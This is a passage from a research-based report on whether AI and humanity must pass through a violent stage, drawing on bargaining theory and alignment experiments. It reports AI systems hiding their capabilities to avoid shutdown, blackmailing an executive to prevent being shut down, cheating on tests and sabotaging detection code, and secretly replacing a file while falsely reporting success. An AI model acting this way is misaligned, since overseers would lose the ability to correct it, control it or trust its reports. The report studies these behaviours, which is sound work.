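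If people's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, they could expect 0.5 from war tomorrow, so the machine would have to leave them at least that much. Peace then gives them at least 1.5 if the machine gives up everything today, which it has good reason to do because war today is worth only 0.2 to it.

| People's chance of winning tomorrow | Value of war today to people | Most that peace can offer people | Result |
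|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 to 1.7 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.5 | Depends on who bargains better tomorrow |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.3 | People attack |

In every row, both sides would do better with a binding split of 1.5 for people and 0.5 for the machine than with war today. In the bottom row, the machine would willingly promise this split, but keeping the promise would mean leaving people 0.5 tomorrow, when the machine could get 0.7 for itself by fighting. People can foresee this, so they attack, even though both sides know a better deal exists and neither has misjudged the odds or acted out of hatred.

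A longer future makes the problem worse. If there were ten days to divide instead of two, and the costs of war stayed the same, people would attack even if their chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.6. War today would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 = 7.8 to them, while peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.1 = 6.5. The machine can compensate them in advance only out of today's share, which is too small to cover nine days of losses. If the machine's power grew a little each day, it could compensate them a little each day, so a slow change is much safer than a sudden one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) similarly suggests that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power.

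In this example people start the war, but their attack need not be violent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, count shutting down or retraining a machine as an attack on it, and if the machine is too weak to resist, nobody gets hurt. People might also stop before they build the stronger machine. So even if bargaining fails, it does not follow that a violent period is necessary. The failure becomes violent if the machine can fight back or if people fight each other over it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that states racing to build advanced AI might go to war with each other.

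### What past shifts in power suggest

Historians have often blamed wars between states on shifts in power. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. He calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

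Critics object to how Allison chose and classified his cases, arguing that some of the rising powers were not overtaking anyone and that some of the wars had other causes. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, 12 wars in 16 cases would be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about half to about nine tenths.

The four peaceful cases show that a shift in power need not lead to war. Both of Allison's cases since the Second World War, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, passed without a war between the main powers. Nuclear weapons may be part of the reason, since they make war so destructive that almost any deal is better. Britain also let the United States overtake it in the early 20th century, but the two countries shared a language, trade and many political ideas, and Britain had little reason to fear that the Americans would wipe it out.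 People might have less in common with a machine and more to fear from it.

### Would people and machines be bad at bargaining?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to machines with roughly human abilities whose aims conflict with ours. He argues that such machines and people would find it unusually hard to make a deal.

Humans and machines might fail to reach a settlement because they disagree about who would win a war. Nobody can work out a machine's chance of winning from its exam scores, and people and machines have never fought a war before. Familiar weapons would also have different effects, since a germ cannot infect a computer. Despite this uncertainty, the two sides could still make a deal if they estimated the odds in the same way, but Goldstein expects them to analyse the evidence differently. He also expects people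 who are used to treating AI as a tool to overestimate their own chances.

A machine might hide its strength as well. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what would happen if people halted any machine they knew was highly capable. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable machines are not too common, all of them hide their abilities, including the well-intentioned ones that value being allowed to continue. People's tests would then not reveal which machines are highly capable. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt AI on capability alone.

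Goldstein also expects fast shifts in power, because developers can improve models by adding data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may help build better ones. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance. A machine that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and one that people allow to improve itself a little becomes a little stronger. In Fearon's theory, stakes like these are hard to bargain over, because whoever gains them can use them to demand more. Goldstein compares them to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives the army holding it an advantage in the next war.

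If a war did start, Goldstein worries that it would be hard to limit. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by respecting an obvious line, such as a coast or a ban on poison gas. It helps that both sides have cities and civilians to lose. A machine may have neither, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

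Goldstein gives good reasons to think that people and machines would find it harder to agree than two states would, but he does not estimate how likely a war is. Most of the obstacles have possible remedies. He proposes measuring better what AI systems can do, limiting how fast they improve, clearly distinguishing military from civilian systems, and perhaps giving machines a territory, such as Antarctica. Limiting the rate of improvement would directly address the problem in the worked example, because people's chance of winning might then fall overnight to 0.6 instead of 0.2. Giving machines a territory seems much less wise, because they could use it as a base in a war.

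Goldstein's theory does not cover machines that are vastly stronger than people. A reader of his LessWrong post about the paper objected that you cannot negotiate with a hurricane, and that AI might be a disaster of that kind. Goldstein largely accepts this limit. He says bargaining models do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict.

### Contracts and property for machines

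Salib and Goldstein describe the present relationship between people and machines as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by betraying the other but both end up worse off. They use these illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine attacks** | 1,000 each | Machine 5,000, people 0 |
| **Machine leaves people alone** | Machine 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

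Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law encourages this by treating an AI system as property. Its owner may delete it at will and has a good reason to replace even a slightly misaligned system with a better one. Threatening the system with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects deletion.

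A right not to be deleted would not solve the problem either. In their illustration, this right lets people exploit an obedient machine but guarantees the machine a payoff of 1,500. The machine obeys because war would bring it only 1,000. If exploitation left it with 900, it would fight. It would also attack even if people left it alone, because a surprise attack could then bring it 5,000. People also could not credibly promise to respect the right for ever.

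Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A machine might, for example, give people a cure for cancer in exchange for computing power. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But many small trades would give each side a reason to keep the other around. A machine with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it for breaking the law.

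Suppose that trade would add 3,000 to what each side gets from peace. Lasting peace would then be worth 6,000 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so neither would want to attack a peaceful opponent. But each would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack. With these numbers, each side would keep the peace only if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

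One objection to giving machines these rights is that they could speed up the shift in power. A machine that can earn money can buy more computers, hire people and pay for political influence, so the trade that makes peace attractive may also make the machine harder to resist later. A machine that could sue would also be harder to switch off. Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a mistake, because people may need to shut them down. Companies might also use machines to avoid blame, a concern critics raised in 2017 when the European Parliament considered a special legal status for robots. For example, a company could give a machine its riskiest contracts and very little money to pay damages.

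### When people have little to offer

Bengio and his colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, also doubt that a balance of power between people and machines would last. Fox similarly worried that people may be unable to reward or punish a superintelligence. Mohseni's model shows how much people would have to offer or threaten if the machine did not care about them.

Suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the machine would lose 6 per cent of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 2 per cent in a conflict, it has no reason to leave them more than 8 per cent. Mohseni assumes that both losses shrink as machines become more capable. If he is right, trade can keep the peace for a while, but the machine would still need to be given good aims.

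Salib and Goldstein think that people may stay useful for longer than this suggests. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even somebody who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary but still earn more by operating. Mohseni replies that the secretary must also produce enough to cover his own living expenses. Horses could still pull things after tractors and cars arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. The two sides are closer than they seem on the most powerful machines, since Salib and Goldstein admit that such machines may not need anything from us and mostly leave them out of their argument.

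A machine that stopped needing people would not necessarily attack them. It might outbid them for land and energy, which could be disastrous without being a war. It might also have no use for what they own, in which case Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing. His main result concerns whether people end up better off than before AI, so it is weak evidence about violence.

Mohseni recommends that people develop ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still stop the next, stronger system. In the worked example, this means securing the 1.5 and 0.5 split today, because tomorrow the machine has no reason to accept it. But nobody yet knows how to write an agreement that a much more capable machine could not escape.

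### A model in which exploitation comes first

In one well-known model, a ruthless stage does come before a peaceful one. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population whose members repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with each other. In each round, two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. A defector who met a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing.

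A strategy consisted of two numbers: the chance of cooperating after the other player had cooperated, and the chance of cooperating after the other had defected. Nowak and Sigmund drew about a hundred strategies at random and added one close to "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation.

At first, defectors spread by exploiting players who cooperated too readily. Once those players had almost disappeared, defectors mostly met each other and earned 1 point a round. The few remaining strict reciprocators earned much more from each other, so they spread and drove out the defectors. A more generous strategy, which always repaid cooperation and forgave about one defection in three, then replaced the strict reciprocators.

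Generosity wins because players make mistakes. When one strict reciprocator defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two can go on punishing each other for a long time. With occasional mistakes, two strict reciprocators average only 2.25 points a round, whereas generous players soon return to cooperating and average nearly 3.

Forgiving too often would invite exploitation. A player who defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the player then cooperates again and the victim retaliates, the player gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. If the victim forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − q). The loss equals the gain when q is one third, so occasional defection would gain points against a victim who forgave more often than that.

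Whether a ruthless stage occurs, and whether it ends, depends on who is in the population at the start. Without the strategy close to tit for tat, defectors usually took over and remained dominant. With enough reciprocators and no easy victims, the stage need not happen. Suppose a population contains only reciprocators who play tit for tat and defectors who always defect, and each match lasts ten rounds. Two reciprocators earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a reciprocator, the defector earns 14 and the reciprocator 9. Reciprocators then do better from the first generation if they make up more than 1 in 17 of the population. Shorter relationships make this harder. Reciprocators need to be more than a third of the population in matches of three rounds, and they can never do better in matches of two.

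Changing the rules can also remove the stage. If a referee fined every defector more than 2 points, players would score more by cooperating, whatever the other player did. Defectors would then fall behind immediately, and nobody would have to learn from being exploited.

The peace at the end may not last either. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak studied a population in which new strategies kept appearing by mutation. Among reciprocators, players who always cooperated could spread because nobody was exploiting them. Defectors could then return and exploit them, and the cycle began again.

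The players in these models are equals who can retaliate and who survive a bad round, so the results apply more to how AI systems might treat each other than to how a superintelligence would treat us. The models also begin with strategies that nobody designed. Developers can choose which systems to release, so they do not have to start with a random population and wait for the defectors to lose.

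### Selection and conflict among AI systems

Competition might still undo those choices. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will keep and copy whichever AI systems give them an advantage. He thinks this will favour systems that deceive, seek power and put their own spread ahead of human welfare. He also doubts that reciprocity would protect people, because machines might gain more by cooperating with each other than with us.

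In Mohseni's model, well-behaved AI systems outcompete badly behaved ones if the bad systems lose more to confiscation, on average, than the good ones leave to people. Suppose a good system leaves 10 per cent of its resources to people, a bad one keeps everything, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch 30 per cent of the bad systems and confiscate half of what they have, a bad system loses 15 per cent on average, so bad systems die out. If monitors catch only 15 per cent, the average loss falls to 7.5 per cent and bad systems spread.

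The result is more fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because some of them will be bad too. With the 30 per cent detection rate, the good systems would win only if bad ones made up less than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside it.

Selection need not favour aggression, though. Customers can abandon a system that cheats them, and developers can retire it. People bred wolves into dogs by choosing which animals reproduced. Hendrycks himself proposes to counter the pressure by designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. He is warning about careless competition, and his argument gives no reason to think that a violent period would end by itself, since selection that favoured ruthless systems would go on favouring them until somebody changed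 the rules.

Intelligence alone would not guarantee peace between AI systems. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a separate skill, and notes that intelligent humans have often failed to avoid wars. But according to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. For example, one system might let another inspect its program to check that it will keep a promise. This could solve the commitment problem between machines even if people had no way to take part.

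But a system that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of extortion and of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to commit first. If two systems each commit to accepting at least 70 per cent of a resource, they cannot make a deal, however intelligent they are. Such commitments may be credible only if people cannot intervene, which would give the systems' owners an incentive to give up control.

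Experiments with language models have produced mixed results. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues put five AI agents in charge of a simulated lake. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish doubled after each month's catch, up to that limit. The agents could therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but most models soon took too much and the stock collapsed. Even the best model sustained its shared resources in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

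Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied successive generations of agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Each agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount given. The most successful half survived, and new agents could see the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up much more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o agents, and did better still when they could spend resources to punish others. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which suggests that the starting population matters here too.

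A later experiment suggests that better reasoning does not reliably make models more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often kept their money while benefiting from the others' contributions, whereas some models without reasoning training cooperated consistently. These were games with small stakes, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones in all three experiments. But the agents' behavior varied greatly with the model and the rules, both of which developers choose.

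## Does harmful behaviour arise as a stage in training, and can training prevent it?

Some language models become hostile during training, but not all do. Whether hostility appears depends on the examples, rewards and instructions that developers use, and researchers have often prevented it or trained it away. They have mostly worked on faults they already knew how to measure, so it is unclear how well training deals with faults that nobody has thought to look for.

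If training contained a necessary hostile stage, every model would misbehave at some point on its way to becoming capable, then stop as the same training continued. The experiments below are relevant to both predictions, but they mostly concern adversarial behaviour rather than violence, because a model in a test can deceive or threaten a fictional employee but has no real person to hurt.

### How a narrow bad habit spreads

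In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The retrained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that humans should be slaves to AI. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad habit.

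The researchers also kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model malicious. Since the code was the same, the earlier harmful behaviour probably came from what the original examples implied about the character of whoever was writing the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 other questions, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on incorrect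 answers in any of the fields made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested that somebody who needed money quickly rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It had a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it became broadly misaligned only after the researchers trained it on bad answers. If models were naturally hostile until safety training, this version should have been hostile from the start.

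To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of separate patterns, called features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten had strong control over misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", was active during the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

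This suggests an explanation that fits Amodei's account of the personas that models pick up in pretraining. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to provide flawed code without a warning. Training on flawed code can therefore succeed by strengthening the malicious character, which also strengthens its other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening single features in models that had previously behaved well produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

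The closest thing to a stage in this research is an abrupt change found by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When they allowed training to make only a very small adjustment to a model, it learned the direction that led to misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, according to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026). They also looked for the simplest models that show the effect, and found it in some with only half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and still wrote coherently 99 per cent of the time.

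However, the abrupt change led into misalignment, and bad examples caused it. Further training on the same examples would not have pushed the model back towards good behaviour. The change may also be less regular than it looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no abrupt internal change that reliably predicted misalignment. The models' internal patterns swung back and forth throughout training, whether their behaviour was getting better or worse.

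Changing the pace of training does not seem to help much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one set of bad examples, and none taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved. They could also predict how well aligned the model's answers would be from its internal activity before it was trained on those examples. This again suggests that harmful behaviour depends on what the model has already learned and what developers train it on next, rather than on a timetable.

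Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the insecure-code model's misaligned answers with a little further training. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Their paper gives the number of examples used as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

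This bad period can pass, but it passes because somebody changes the training, and the recovery may not be very secure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, models at first recovered almost immediately, but this quick recovery turned out to depend on superficial features of the training examples. Once the researchers evened out those features, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

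### When cheating pays

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but many could accidentally reward cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that had those loopholes. As it learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage work. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

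MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: stopping the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the result with the computer-security class. If cheating breaks no rule, learning to cheat gives the model less reason to take on the character of a cheat. Similarly, we don't conclude that somebody who bluffs at poker lies to their friends, because bluffing is within the rules of the game.

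In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that correct solutions failed. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran, or by recognising the test questions and returning the expected answers. They then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations, one from a scenario where the model could blackmail somebody, and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague.

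The runs in which the model learned to cheat ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated but scored about as well as if it had never learned to. Jose and Stastny started from the same model each time, and changing a few lines of instructions or closing the loopholes changed how it developed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful behaviour is a necessary stage.

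They also tried to inoculate the model in advance, which would be useful if developers could not control its later training. They added about 56,000 artificial documents to its training that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weak tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking and kept that view when challenged. But as with Kohlberg's dilemmas, the right opinions did not guarantee good conduct. Once the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character.

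Other researchers have had more trouble finding the link between cheating and wider misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic work with openly available models in 2026. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. Average misalignment was highest when an instruction asked the model to cheat, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the rates were too low and too uncertain to say much about inoculation. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that a model became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight after learning to cheat on real coding tasks, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

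These disagreements make it less certain that inoculation works and that cheating leads to other misconduct. If some models cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, a developer who leaves some loopholes open will not always produce a hostile model. Even if inoculation works, it leaves the model cheating, so a developer who can close the loophole should do that first.

### Do stories about hostile machines make machines hostile?

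Amodei's worry about science fiction is one case of what researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from its training text that AI systems deceive people and seize power, and then behaves that way itself.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible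 actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had based the artificial documents on only some of these scenarios, so that they could use the rest to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
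| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, and the bad ones had a small effect that did not carry over. The model trained on extra text about bad AI chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so it would be wrong to describe it as hostile. The comparison with filtered text is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

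After all four models went through the same post-training, however, the one trained on extra text about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. This gives a little support to the idea that a machine has to learn about harm, but text about harm was enough, and nobody had to be harmed. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the extra misalignment lasted after post-training.

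The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did best after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Adding them lowered scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

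These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train only one of each. Good examples in pretraining also failed to protect the models from emergent misalignment later. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, tested the same approach. Jose and Stastny report that the benefits it found often disappeared after further post-training or in more realistic tests.

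Predictions of a violent stage are also training text. Amodei's warning that belief in doom can be self-fulfilling was about people, but the belief might also affect models trained on text that expresses it. A few more essays would hardly matter, since billions of extra tokens about badly behaved AI changed the result by only six points. Still, if a model threatens people partly because it was trained on text about machines threatening people, its threats are weak independent evidence for the prediction. The results don't call for censorship, because adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and many of those examples described an AI system that considered the harmful option and rejected it.

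### Blackmail in simulated offices

The blackmail that Amodei described comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues with Anthropic. They put 16 leading models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. It threatened exposure rather than force, so the blackmail falls outside this report's definition of violence. A more contrived scenario came closer to violence: the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most of the models did so at least some of the time.

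Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports a blackmail rate of zero on this test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025. Anthropic had deliberately changed its training after Claude 4, and it ran experiments on which changes helped, so the drop does not necessarily mean that blackmail was a stage that the models passed through on their own.

Anthropic's researchers now think the behaviour came mostly from pretraining, although they had wondered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded it. They think post-training failed to discourage it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools or act for itself. When they ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, its misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off. In a post quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the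 company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. This agrees with Tice and colleagues' results, but the published experiments do not separate the effect of stories about AI from that of stories about human blackmailers.

Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI system refusing to commit sabotage or preserve itself in situations like those in the test, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the same answers to include the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Because those examples differ so much from the test, the improvement is less likely to be specific to it. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable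 AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

Good behaviour can persist through further training. Anthropic gave several versions of a small model different starting points, then trained them all by reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The versions that began better behaved continued to behave better than the others. Anthropic has also found that a model learns more from alignment training if it is first trained on documents explaining how it should behave, whether the later training uses 1,250 examples or 80,000. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The benefits extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen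 or weaken good behaviour, depending on what it rewards.

A model that passed the blackmail test could still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six developers and found them. In one simulation, a model that objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone to plan. In others, models helped a company founder conceal a suspicious payment, mislabelled data to influence a result, or coached people to disclose confidential information.

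Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adapted them to particular models, so their results are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in normal use. The results do show that models still misbehaved in other ways after one kind of misconduct had stopped. In several of the failures, the model harmed somebody by obeying its user, which is quite unlike a rebellion.

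### Can training remove what models learn from people?

On a more pessimistic account, a model learns coercion from human history, so no training can remove it. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, start from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships are of four basic kinds: people share things within a group, defer to rank, trade favours equally, or bargain over a price. The written record contains all four, and Sornette and colleagues think a language model learns them along with the circumstances in which people use each one.

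Sornette and colleagues treat blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary dealing, on a scale with ultimatums, unequal treaties and a monopoly's take-it-or-leave-it contracts. It combines a superior's power to impose terms with a market exchange, in which the blackmailer offers silence in return for something. In their account, a model that has sensitive information, faces shutdown and has few other options is in a position where people have often used coercion, so it produces coercion too. Post-training, they argue, makes cooperative behaviour more prominent but doesn't remove the coercive behaviour. They therefore call any suppression "conditional, fragile, and context-dependent", and compare it with human self-control, which tends to fail under stress.

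Much of the evidence fits this. The features that Wang and colleagues found respond to characters from pretraining text, and a small amount of bad training makes the model act like those characters again. Safety training on conversations also failed to carry over to tasks in which the model acted on its own, as one would expect if good behaviour depended on the setting.

But a model can know how to coerce people without being disposed to do it, just as most adults understand blackmail and never try it. A model needs that knowledge to recognise a blackmailer or write a crime novel, so removing it would make little sense as a goal of training. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on text about AI systems considering bad actions and declining them behaved far better than the one trained on little text about AI.

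The result of the blackmail test is also hard for Sornette and colleagues to explain. Claude's rate fell from 96 per cent to zero, even though the test contains the pressures they expect to bring coercion back, namely a threat to the model's operation and one-sided control of a secret. They could answer that this is only one context and that coercion will reappear in others, as the newer simulations partly suggest. That may be right, but unless they say how often, the claim is hard to disprove, because any success could be treated as a special case. A fairer test would track how often misconduct appears across a wide range of new scenarios in successive generations of models.

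Even if Sornette and colleagues are right, coercion that a model learned from human text would not end at a set stage. They therefore recommend managing a model's incentives and the situations in which people use it, which would have to continue indefinitely.

### Automated repair, and what the tests miss

AI systems can now do some of the work of correcting other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten faults, including deception, power seeking, flattery and reward hacking. The agents worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model, and shared the results with each other. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

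The researchers scored a method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closes half of the gap to 100 per cent. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares from three to five tests, so an agent that closed half of the gap on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. This stopped agents from concentrating on the easy tests.

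For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven faults on which human researchers also proposed methods, the best automated method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the 28 people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

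If this continues to work, correction could keep up with capability better than it would with human researchers alone. But Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that checked its plans. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

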